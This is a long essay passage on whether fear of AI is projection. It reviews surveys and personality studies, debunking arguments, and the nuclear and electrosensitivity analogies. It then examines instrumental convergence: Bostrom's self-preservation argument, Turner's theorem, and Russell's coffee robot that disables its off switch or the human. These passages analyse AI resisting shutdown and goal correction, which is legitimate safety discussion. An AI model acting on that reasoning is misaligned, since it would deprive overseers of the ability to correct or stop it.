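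Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems (the software that picks what to show people on Netflix or Amazon) into two versions, only one of which used human terms. For example, that version stated that nobody fully understands how language models think and make decisions, while the other referred instead to the mechanisms behind them. A further group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, including whether humans might one day be unable to turn it off.

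In an analysis of 815 responses, anthropomorphic wording made little or no difference to what people thought, but the articles about catastrophe made a substantial difference. This suggests that a few poorly chosen verbs are not what frightens the public. Hou and colleagues point out that a slower effect is still possible, since participants read for one session and people hear about machines that "think" for years.

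In related experiments, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*) described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both, or neither. Describing it as sentient did more than describing it as autonomous to make people think it had a mind, but describing it as autonomous did more to make them see AI as a threat. The effect of sentience on perceived threat was inconsistent.

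*Lemoine Syndrome* attributes fear of AI to people imagining a mind that isn't there, but the description that most strongly suggested a mind was not the most frightening one. Autonomy also isn't simply an illusion, because companies sell AI agents to carry out tasks without someone watching each step.

Seeing an AI system as human-like can be reassuring. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) examined people's reactions to AI that supports decisions, and measured their knowledge of finance. People who found the AI more human-like had more confidence in its competence, which led them to see less risk. This effect was strongest among people who knew least about finance. Anthropomorphism may therefore mislead people into seeing too little risk, rather than too much, as critics complain.

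### Who worries about AI

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. These figures don't show what people are concerned about, and some worries, such as those about electricity bills, have not been explained as projection.

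In a 2023 survey cited by Pauketat and colleagues, 48 per cent of American adults agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. But people can agree with a survey statement without worrying much about it, so it helps to see how this fear ranks against others.

*What's scaring people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, makes that comparison. In October 2025 he and his colleagues showed 403 people in the United States descriptions of 16 possible problems, one at a time, and asked how much each concerned them, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The median person's average score was 2.63. Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth, the gradual ceding of control to AI seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Apart from the top three and the bottom one (the suffering of AI systems themselves), the scores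 were close together, so the exact order in the middle doesn't mean much. Still, people worried most about things that humans do to other humans.

The participants were also more worried for society than for themselves. Thirty-five per cent expressed high concern about AI's effects on their own lives, compared with 55 per cent for its effects on society. Of all participants, 43 per cent were more worried about society than about themselves, and only 2.4 per cent were more worried about themselves. If people's fear were mainly about their own standing, one might expect the reverse. This is only weak evidence against the insecurity explanation, though, because a person who is projecting could easily describe a private fear as a public one.

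In the same study, age, gender, education, politics, class, income, religion and other characteristics together accounted for just 8 per cent of the variation in people's average concern scores. Women were slightly more concerned than men, and spiritual people slightly more than others. Class and income, the study's closest measures of status, made no clear difference. They are only rough measures, however, since a well-paid lawyer may feel more threatened by AI than a badly paid cleaner does.

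Knowledge made no clear difference either. This counts against Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), two of whom work for the company Holistic AI, who argue that a lack of education about AI is one of the greatest drivers of concern about existential risk. If they were right, people who know more should worry less. But participants in the Clearer Thinking study rated their own knowledge, which people often do inaccurately, and only ten claimed to be experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts more familiar with safety concepts are somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated.

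### Are worried people just anxious people?

A simpler psychological explanation, which doesn't involve projection, is that anxious people worry about AI because they are anxious in general. Psychologists can check this by measuring neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions.

More neurotic people do seem to view AI slightly more negatively. *GAAIS-J*, a study of a Japanese questionnaire on attitudes to AI, found a correlation of 0.14 between neuroticism and negative attitudes. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.) Squaring 0.14 shows that neuroticism accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in those attitudes. The correlations with conscientiousness (−0.23) and agreeableness (−0.22) were stronger, and people who scored lower on these traits tended to be more negative. If the link with neuroticism were a reason to dismiss negative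 attitudes to AI, the links with these two traits would be slightly stronger reasons.

*The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* reports a correlation of −0.26 between neuroticism and negative attitudes toward AI among 253 Chinese medical students. Taken at face value, this result means the more anxious students were less negative about AI. But the more open-minded and agreeable students scored higher on both positive and negative attitudes. This makes comparison with the Japanese result risky, because the researchers may have scored the negative questions in reverse, in which case the two studies agree.

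Both studies measured general attitudes, which could include finding AI annoying. Two others come closer to measuring fear. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* asked about ChatGPT as a danger to humanity and found that extraverted women were less likely to see it that way. *From Locus of Control to Fear* surveyed 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults in July 2023. Most were women, and the average age was 21. Those who found uncertainty hard to bear were more afraid of robots and AI. Feeling in control of their own lives had no direct relationship with this fear, which is a little surprising if the fear comes from a sense of powerlessness.

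Temperament affects how people react to AI. Someone who dislikes uncertainty may be more bothered than others by not knowing how AI will behave, but this isn't projection, because AI's future behaviour really is uncertain.

### Jobs, self-esteem and the end of the world

Researchers have found stronger links between AI and insecurity at work. *Exploring the impact of AI technostress on physicians' job insecurity and performance* surveyed physicians at three Taiwanese hospitals and found that a feeling that AI threatened their self-esteem was the dominant influence on their job insecurity. This is close to what the insecurity version predicts, but the outcome was fear for their jobs, and nobody asked the physicians whether AI might escape human control.

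The study also found, unexpectedly, that doctors felt less secure when AI was more reliable. If they were merely inventing the threat, they would have no particular reason to worry more about more reliable AI.

Among university teachers, the link between low confidence in using AI and anxiety about it depended heavily on the type of anxiety. *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* found a correlation of −0.59 between confidence and overall anxiety about AI, so less confident teachers tended to be more anxious. Anxiety about losing one's job to AI had much weaker reported correlations with particular kinds of confidence, between −0.21 and −0.30. The overall score also includes worries about learning to use AI, which are unsurprising in people who doubt they can use it.

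Many studies of "AI anxiety" add different fears together in this way. *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* describes a common scheme with four parts: anxiety about learning, anxiety about jobs, unease at how opaque AI systems are, and "sociotechnical blindness". The last means mistaken beliefs about how autonomous AI is, including the belief that it may operate independently of human oversight. After the Hugging Face attack, that belief looks less like a symptom, and a scale that counts it as one presupposes that the sceptics are right.

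*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), a review for psychiatrists, separates the fears more carefully into losing one's occupation, loss of control, threats to human identity and catastrophe. The distinction matters because people who have one fear often have the others. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) asked 1,850 people about five risks, including job losses, existential threats and losing control over our lives. Their answers were correlated closely enough (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was 0.83 out of 1) that the researchers could combine them into a single score. A link between insecurity and that score might come entirely from the question about jobs.

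### Why a correlation isn't enough

A strong link between insecurity and concern about AI could mean that insecure people are projecting, or that AI really threatens some people more than others, making those people both insecure and concerned.

Suppose AI threatens illustrators' work much more than plumbers'. Among 100 illustrators, 60 feel insecure and 60 worry about AI; among 100 plumbers, 20 feel insecure and 20 worry about AI. Suppose also that nobody is projecting, so that within each trade, insecure people are no more likely to worry about AI than secure people are. A researcher who surveys all 200 without asking about their jobs will find that half of the insecure people worry about AI, but only a third of the secure ones. This difference arises because illustrators are more likely than plumbers both to feel insecure and to worry about AI, but to the researcher it would look as if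 insecurity were causing the worry.

Beliefs about AI can also cause insecurity. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* treats job insecurity and threats to professional identity as results of the belief that AI may replace one's job. That seems a sensible way to think about a translator who was confident until they saw what the software could do.

Some questionnaires make the problem worse by measuring insecurity and fear of AI at once. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of AI conspiracy beliefs, asked people whether they felt powerless "because of AI". The question is reasonable, but the answers can't show whether people who already felt powerless became afraid of AI as a result. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* has a similar limitation for this purpose, because it counts a threat to social status as part of the perceived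 threat from AI. A correlation between that measure and status anxiety would arise partly because both include worry about status.

To test the insecurity version directly, researchers would need to measure threatened status without mentioning AI, for instance by asking people how much their self-respect depends on being clever and whether they feel their standing is slipping. They would also need to ask about specific beliefs, such as the chance that an AI system escapes human control within ten years, separately from the chance that AI takes the respondent's job. And they would need to control for knowledge of AI, preferably measured with a quiz. None of these studies does all three, though one that does may well exist.

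An experiment would be better still. Researchers could use the method of Govorun and colleagues, asking half the participants to write about an intellectual failure and half about a success, and then ask everyone how likely AI is to escape human control. Random assignment would spread the illustrators and plumbers evenly between the groups. If those who wrote about a failure gave higher odds, insecurity would be affecting their beliefs about AI.

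Questions about extinction would be especially useful because extinction would kill people whatever their jobs. Differences in how exposed people's jobs are to AI can't easily explain why insecure people would rate that risk higher. The researchers should also ask about an unrelated risk, such as an asteroid strike, in case writing about failure makes people gloomy about everything.

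## Whether explaining a fear shows it to be false

If researchers ran that experiment and found that insecurity makes people expect more danger from AI, it would still be a mistake to conclude that AI will stay under control. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief true or false solely by where it came from.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonizing skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some have suggested that his ideas about alienation came from the disease. Perhaps they did, but the ideas could still be right. Anyone who wants to reject them has to find something wrong with the reasons Marx gave.

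The writer C. S. Lewis called a common form of this mistake Bulverism, which means assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. He named it after Ezekiel Bulver, a character he invented in an essay from the 1940s. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father said so only because he was a man. Lewis did not object to explaining an error psychologically, but his rule, which Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, is that a critic has to prove the error first.

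Bulver's father was right about triangles. He may also have been a pompous man who enjoyed correcting his wife, but that doesn't affect whether his claim was true.

*Lemoine Syndrome* comes close to Bulverism because it argues about the scientists but not the machines. Richard Seymour avoids Bulverism by arguing about both.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Lewis's rule works well for a theorem about triangles, because anyone can check it. The rule is harder to follow with Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent figure, which most readers could only trust or distrust. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) starts from the fact that most of what we believe comes from what other people tell us.

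Suppose you learn that an adviser you trusted had reached his opinion by tossing a coin. You haven't learned that he is wrong, but you no longer have any reason to agree with him. This is a debunking argument: an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Kahane sets out the general form like this:

1. Causal premise: some factor explains why a person believes a claim.
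2. Epistemic premise: that factor is "off track", meaning that it doesn't lead people towards the truth about such claims.
3. Therefore, the person's belief is unjustified.

One of Kahane's examples is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much, so her admiration is no evidence of what he is like. Kahane says self-interest, vanity and pessimism can distort beliefs in the same way.

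However, a debunking argument works only if the off-track factor fully explains the belief. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. That is no reason to doubt relativity, because once Einstein took up physics he had evidence for it. Similarly, a student might start reading about AI because she is nervous, and then come across good arguments that it is dangerous. To debunk her belief, a critic would have to show that her nervousness also determined how she judged those arguments.

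White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with an ordinary example. He believes that a man called Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it. So "you believe that because..." is a criticism only if the sentence ends with something that isn't a reason for the belief. The accusation depends on the word "just". If a critic tells Hubinger that he just believes in the danger because he is insecure, the critic is claiming both that Hubinger is insecure and that evidence plays no part in his belief.

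Critics who make this claim need support for both premises. The causal premise is about what goes on in particular people's heads, and psychologists have hardly begun to test whether insecurity makes anyone expect an AI takeover. Kahane makes a similar complaint about philosophers who use evolution to explain moral intuitions, calling their causal premise extremely ambitious. He regards Nietzsche's historical explanation of Christian morality as sketchy speculation at best.

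The epistemic premise is also less obvious than it looks. People sometimes feel outclassed by machines because the machines are good, as with the Taiwanese doctors who worried more about more reliable AI. How dangerous an AI system could be depends partly on how capable it is, so this sort of insecurity is a poor guide to danger but better than chance. The premise applies better to someone who has felt insecure since school and would feel threatened by any new machine.

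Even if both premises are true, it follows only that a person isn't justified in believing the claim. Kahane stresses that the claim may still be true. He also distinguishes whether a belief is justified from whether it could be justified. For example, a researcher might fear AI for a bad reason even though a paper he has never read gives a good one.

Kahane argues that debunking matters most where people have run out of reasons and can only appeal to intuition. An estimate of AI risk such as 10 per cent always depends partly on judgement that nobody can fully spell out. If that judgement doesn't track the actual risk, the estimate is poor evidence. An argument such as instrumental convergence has its steps written out, so anyone can check them for mistakes.

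### How much a warning is worth

Insecurity will usually explain only part of a warning. Kahane's three lines don't cover what a reader should do then, but the reader can work it out with simple arithmetic using a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of serious danger from AI. We can picture this as 100 possible worlds that look the same to her, 10 of them dangerous and 90 safe. Then a researcher gives a warning. If researchers like him give warnings in 60 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 20 per cent of the safe ones, she would hear the warning in 6 dangerous worlds and 18 safe ones. Six of those 24 worlds are dangerous, so her estimate should rise to 25 per cent.

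Now suppose she learns that the researcher hates the idea of a machine cleverer than he is, and that people like that often raise false alarms. She decides that he would give the warning in 40 per cent of the safe worlds, which cuts the ratio to 1.5. He would then give it in 6 dangerous worlds and 36 safe ones, so the chance of danger given his warning is 6 in 42, or about 14 per cent.

Finally, suppose his insecurity explains the warning completely. He would then give it in 60 per cent of dangerous worlds and 60 per cent of safe ones, so the ratio is 1. She hears it in 6 dangerous worlds and 54 safe ones. The chance of danger is therefore 6 out of 60, or 10 per cent, the same as before she heard the warning.

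| How much of the warning insecurity explains | Warns if there is a danger | Warns if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Part | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |

This calculation is quicker with odds. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the first number by a likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, which is a 25 per cent chance.

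So a completely successful debunking takes this reader from 25 per cent back to 10 per cent. It removes evidence she thought she had, but gives her no evidence that AI is safe. Her estimate would fall below 10 per cent only if the warning were more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one, which would be very unusual.

Her estimate could still fall below ten per cent. If she based that figure on earlier warnings from equally insecure people, she should discount those too. She might also reason that calm, well-informed people would have noticed a real danger and spoken up, so their silence would be evidence of safety. But this is a separate argument, and a critic who relies on it has to show that these people really are silent.

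### Nuclear phobia

Psychiatrists have treated fear of a new technology as a psychological problem before. In 1958 a World Health Organization (WHO) study group reported on the mental health aspects of the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and looked to human psychology to explain much of the public's anxiety. The World Federation for Mental Health set up a committee concerned with panic and how people behave after accidents. In 1980 the American psychiatrist Robert DuPont, who specialised in phobias, examined television coverage of nuclear power and diagnosed "nuclear phobia".

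Some of the hazards were real. In the same year as the WHO report, six Yugoslav scientists received too much radiation while experimenting with an arrangement of nuclear fuel that can sustain a chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency called the case tragic and a reminder of the need for extreme caution. At about the same time, scientific advisers in the United States acknowledged a remote possibility that a reactor accident could spread radioactivity over thousands of square miles. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded six years after DuPont's diagnosis.

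It wasn't neurotic to think that radiation causes cancer, either. The Life Span Study has followed 94,000 survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan since 1950. According to Medical News Today, it shows that survivors have a clearly higher lifetime risk of cancer and that the risk of solid cancers depends on the dose.

In fairness to the psychiatrists, nuclear accidents do cause a lot of psychological harm. After Chernobyl, people who had been near the radiation reported poor health or unexplained physical symptoms three to four times as often as a comparison group, according to *Summary by WHO*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Among mothers who had been pregnant at the time and came from areas of compulsory evacuation, 31 per cent believed their children had memory problems. domain-b's *Nuclear disaster radiation affects mental health worse than physical health* (2015) quotes Koichi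 Tanigawa of Fukushima Medical University, who said the public received a fairly low dose from the 2011 accident at Fukushima. He expected no discernible effects on physical health but said psychological and social problems had devastated people's lives.

So people's fear of radiation can be far out of proportion to the dose, and a psychiatrist who says so may well be right. But a psychiatrist can't tell you how likely a reactor is to fail. If fear of nuclear energy was largely psychological, that was a good reason not to treat public anxiety as evidence that reactors were dangerous. The engineers still had to check the reactors. (None of this shows that opponents of nuclear power were right overall. A person could accept that the hazards were real and still think nuclear power worth having.)

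The WHO later responded to at least one public worry by examining what people were worried about. IAEA records show that in 1979 the WHO convened a working group on the health effects of plutonium and similar elements to satisfy public concern.

One can also explain why the psychiatrists made this diagnosis. The historian Ran Zwigenberg argues in *Healing a Sick World* that research into the bomb, and the belief that atomic energy would revolutionise society, played an important part in the worldwide growth of psychiatry after the war. A profession that is growing partly because of atomic anxiety has some reason to find it everywhere. Explaining the diagnosis this way doesn't show that it was wrong, just as the psychiatrists' explanation of people's fear didn't show that reactors were safe.

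### Electromagnetic hypersensitivity

Some people say that the electromagnetic fields from phones, wi-fi and other electrical devices give them headaches, disturb their sleep or make them tired. *Electrohypersensitivity* (de Vocht and Röösli, 2025) reports survey estimates of the share of people with this condition, ranging from 1.5 per cent in Sweden in 1997 to 13 per cent in Taiwan in 2007, though the Taiwanese figure was 4 per cent five years later. Many of these people say they react within minutes, which makes the claim fairly easy to test.

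Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues (2007), in *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms*, tested it with signals like those from a phone mast:

1. They recruited 56 people who said they were sensitive and 120 who didn't, and began with an open session, in which people knew whether the signal was on.
2. Twelve of the sensitive people and six of the others dropped out after the first session. The rest went on to double-blind sessions, in which neither they nor the researchers knew whether the signal was on.
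3. The researchers asked people how they felt and measured their heart rate, blood volume pulse and skin conductance.

*Electromagnetic hypersensitivity* (Rubin, Das Munshi and Wessely, 2005) reviewed 31 trials of this kind. Rubin's 2010 update, *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields (formerly 'electromagnetic hypersensitivity')*, brought the total to 46 trials and 1,175 volunteers. It found no robust evidence that the fields triggered symptoms, but it did find support for a nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect something to harm them.

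According to de Vocht and Röösli, participants in the trials with both open and blind sessions reported symptoms when they knew the signal was on, but the signal had no effect on them when they didn't know. In some experiments, people even reported symptoms after researchers falsely told them they were being exposed. In *Symptom Presentation in Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance With Attribution to Electromagnetic Fields*, Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed two earlier double-blind studies according to whether participants believed the signal was on. They too found evidence of a nocebo effect.

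The psychological diagnosis was legitimate here because researchers could change the signal and people's beliefs independently, and the symptoms went with the beliefs. Neither the WHO study group nor DuPont had a comparable test, since nobody can switch a reactor's dangers on and off without the people living nearby knowing.

A headache was about as likely with the signal off as with it on, so it was no evidence that the signal was on. The trials also produced evidence against the claim that the fields cause symptoms within minutes. If the claim were true, people should have had more symptoms when the signal was on, even if they didn't know it was on, and they didn't. That result could lower a reader's estimate of the claim's probability below its starting point, which a debunking argument about the sufferers' personalities could not do.

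*The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging* objects that the trials depend on what people say they feel, and that researchers may not have removed every other source of electromagnetic pollution from the room. But if that pollution was making people ill, they should also have felt ill when they knew the signal was off.

Other critics say that each sufferer reacts to a different kind of field, or that the stress of being tested hides the effect. De Vocht and Röösli reply that some researchers have tailored the exposure to each participant and others have run the trials in participants' homes, with no difference in the results. They admit that short trials can't rule out long-term effects. Observational studies haven't found any, but they provide weaker evidence. They also admit that no number of trials could prove that no sensitive person exists.

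The sufferers need not be lying, and the nocebo effect may not fully explain their symptoms. De Vocht and Röösli describe an alternative, which recent work seems to favour, in which people who are already unwell look for a cause and settle on electromagnetic fields. The researchers therefore ruled out the fields as the cause before they had agreed on another explanation, an order consistent with Lewis's argument.

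No one can run a trial like this on human extinction. A weaker check is whether people's fear responds to the things that would make AI more or less dangerous. Jacob Coxon passes a small test of this kind, since he exempts current models from his warning. Someone who would fear AI whatever it was like would presumably fear current models too. The test is only a small one because a danger that always lies in the future is hard to check.

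### Alexander's reply to Chiang

Ted Chiang claimed that technologists imagine ruthless machines because they run ruthless companies. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, complained on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2018 that Chiang had diagnosed an entire region of California. Alexander said he is very reluctant to assume that a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient very well. He has seen people hear a patient say "I think my husband hates our kids", decide that the patient unconsciously hates the children, and then be shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them.

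Alexander's main argument is that anyone who looks for resemblances will find them, and he illustrates this with parodies. In one, Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because star physicists like him helped science departments suck up money that should have gone to the humanities. In another, Watson and Crick imagined two molecules wrapped around each other because they worked closely together. Black holes and the double helix exist even though someone can find these resemblances.

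The parodies work because a resemblance is about as easy to find whether a belief is true or false, so finding one is very weak evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The joke about Einstein would have worked just as well if black holes had turned out not to exist.

But unlike black holes, a superintelligence has never been observed, and people's habits have more influence on what they imagine when there is little evidence. Alexander shows that Chiang's method is unreliable, but Chiang could still be right about Silicon Valley.

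Alexander also compares AI with climate change. Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, and some people in Hollywood have behaved appallingly, but nobody concludes that global warming is a projection of celebrities' guilt, because the theory came from elsewhere. He says the worry about AI didn't start with technology billionaires either. Besides Bostrom, he names Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and says that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed the idea before the billionaires did. This is a stronger objection to Chiang than the parodies are, because Chiang assumes the fear came from running ruthless companies, and these people never ran one.

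Alexander thinks the Hollywood version sounds sillier than Chiang's only because we already accept that global warming is real. He is probably right, but we accept global warming because scientists have measured it, and his essay offers no similar evidence about AI. When some readers complained about this in the comments, he answered that he would reply to an argument about the machines if Chiang ever made one, and pointed them to answers he had written earlier. One reader thought Chiang had made one by saying that a superintelligence could take almost any form. Another replied that it would then be rash to assume most of those forms are safe to live with.

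### Explaining the people who aren't worried

The same method applies to people who dismiss the risk. Hardly anyone wants to believe that a catastrophe is coming, so wishful thinking could explain much of their calm. An engineer who has spent thirty years building AI may be too proud of it to think it could kill anyone, rather like Kahane's doting mother. Someone who sells AI, or the chips it runs on, loses money if customers become afraid of it.

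Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort sceptical arguments by the kind of mistaken thinking they see in each. They hope to reveal the sceptics' motives, but later admit that they can't judge in good faith whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. They blame the lack of urgency about AI on a lack of education, which is also how Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain explain people's concern.

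Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy label the sceptics' arguments as mistakes at the start, which is the habit Lewis disliked, but they then answer those arguments. For example, some sceptics say that superintelligence is centuries away, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that working out how to make it safe could take even longer. That reply is worth considering whatever the sceptics' motives are.

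Explaining away a warning and explaining away a reassurance can cancel out. Suppose the reader who started at 10 per cent hears the researcher's warning, and then hears a sceptic say that there is nothing to worry about. Sceptics like him say so in 30 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 90 per cent of the safe ones, so the likelihood ratio for his reassurance is a third. If the two men reached their views independently, she can multiply the warning's ratio of 3 by a third to get 1, which leaves her at 10 per cent. If she then learns that vanity completely explains the warning and wishful thinking completely explains the reassurance, both ratios become 1, and she is still at 10 per cent.

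If she debunks only one of them, her answer changes a lot. She gets odds of 1 to 27, or about 4 per cent, if she dismisses the researcher and trusts the sceptic, and 25 per cent if she does the reverse. Her choice of whom to psychoanalyse can make the danger look six or seven times larger. A reader who finds bias only in people she disagrees with should probably look first for bias in herself, as the words "Including Ourselves" in Ballantyne's title suggest.

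The explanations cancel out only if they are equally strong, and nobody has measured either well enough to know whether they are. Kahane points out that both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations, and that debunking one side doesn't justify believing the other. Even if the explanations did cancel exactly, the reader would be left with her original 10 per cent. If that came from a feeling, someone could debunk it too, but if it came from an argument about what machines would do, she would have to find out whether the argument is sound.

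## Whether the case for AI risk assumes human motives

The main argument about what powerful machines would do is instrumental convergence. If it assumes that machines would have a primate's urge to dominate, then Steven Pinker, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun have a good objection to it. If it doesn't, they have refuted an easier argument instead.

### The premises

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still be harmful. He thought that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his claim was that designers would have to work to prevent this behaviour, not that it was inevitable.

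Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* but objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. Most people file tax returns because filing keeps them out of trouble and so helps them get other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file.

Bostrom's paper opens with a warning against anthropomorphism. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed that a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like us than the monster, which evolved and so might care about food, injury and its young. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

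He then defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals might be (a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake). Zador and LeCun also separate intelligence from goals. But they conclude in Scientific American that machines will serve whatever goals we set, whereas Bostrom concludes that a machine's intelligence won't protect us if we set a bad one.

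His argument about self-preservation then runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. If the agent is still running later, it can often do things that make the goal more likely to be achieved.
3. So it has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own survival.
4. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise reasons of this kind and act on them.
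5. Therefore, many intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to try to keep running.

The same reasoning applies to computing power, knowledge and raw materials, which help with most goals. It also applies to keeping the goal unchanged. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi will calculate fewer of them if somebody gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

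This argument makes no reference to ambition, aggression or fear of death. It does assume that the machine has a lasting goal and is good at working out how to achieve it, and a sceptic can dispute either assumption. Richard Seymour disputes the first, saying that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. But a chess program doesn't long to win either, and we can still usually predict that it will protect its king. Bostrom's argument requires goals only in this limited sense, and he even allows for machines with nothing resembling human beliefs or desires.

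He adds qualifications that people tend to drop when they repeat the argument. Software that can copy itself may not try to preserve any one copy. An agent may have good reason to change its own goals, for instance to convince others that it will keep its side of a bargain. And for an agent that lacks advanced technology or faces equally powerful rivals, acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile.

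### Three rooms and an off switch

A small example shows why staying switched on serves so many goals. Suppose a household robot can either press its own off switch or go through a door. If it presses the switch, the only possible outcome is that it is off. If it goes through the door, it can end up in the kitchen, the garage or the garden.

Suppose someone gives the robot a goal by picking one of these four outcomes at random. The robot should press the switch if they pick "off" and go through the door if they pick any of the other three. So avoiding the off switch is the best choice in three cases out of four, even though the robot has no feelings about being off. With 99 rooms beyond the door, it would be the best choice in 99 cases out of 100.

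In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues used this sort of counting to prove that, in a broad class of simplified environments, most possible goals make it best to keep options open, which usually means staying switched on.

But developers don't choose goals at random. They train a system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and they want it to switch off when asked. If their training made "off" the favoured outcome nine times out of ten, the robot should go through the door only one time in ten. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often training produces a goal that makes the off switch an obstacle, which is the most important question in practice.

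### The coffee robot

LeCun posted his and Zador's article on Facebook in 2019, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. One commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out that the people most worried about AI expect it to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and that LeCun had never addressed this.

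Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, then described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot's best plan must include pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would interfere. If that chance is 5 per cent, the robot delivers the coffee 95 per cent of the time if it leaves the human alone and 100 per cent of the time if it presses the button. The robot needs "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions" to reach that conclusion.

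Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the robot's best plan, since other humans might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He was right that this changes the calculation. If switching off the human carried a 10 per cent chance that someone would destroy the robot before it delivered the coffee, the robot would do better to leave the human alone and risk being switched off. Zador added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. He thought people fixate on killing because humans so often resort to it, which amounts to saying that they project human behaviour onto robots. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

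LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, he said, it no longer has a reason to protect itself. He also said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or to leave themselves no way to correct it later. Even if they did, he argued, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine built only to neutralise it would win if the two had similar computing resources.

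Bostrom had already considered an agent with a finite goal, making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them to become slightly more certain that it had succeeded, using ever more resources. But it would do this only if it lost nothing it cared about by recounting, so even a small penalty for wasted effort ought to stop it. LeCun is probably right that modest tasks are safer than open-ended ones.

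LeCun's main argument was that competent people would no more build AI without safeguards than they would build cars without brakes. Russell answered that people give machines the wrong objective all the time, and cited social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as an admission that Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reaches billions of people, since otherwise it wouldn't have needed to stop. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because he thought people correct bad side effects when they see them.

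By this point the argument was no longer really about human drives. LeCun suggested that both men might accept that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed objective, so designers must be able to update it. They still disagreed about the risk of building a powerful system whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Bostrom's paper gives a reason to expect such an objective, though the word "somehow" makes it sound like a freak accident. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal.

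Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can handle badly specified objectives. He said that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of success and Russell would not. The difference matters because a 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. Bengio also pointed out that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave people less time to react.

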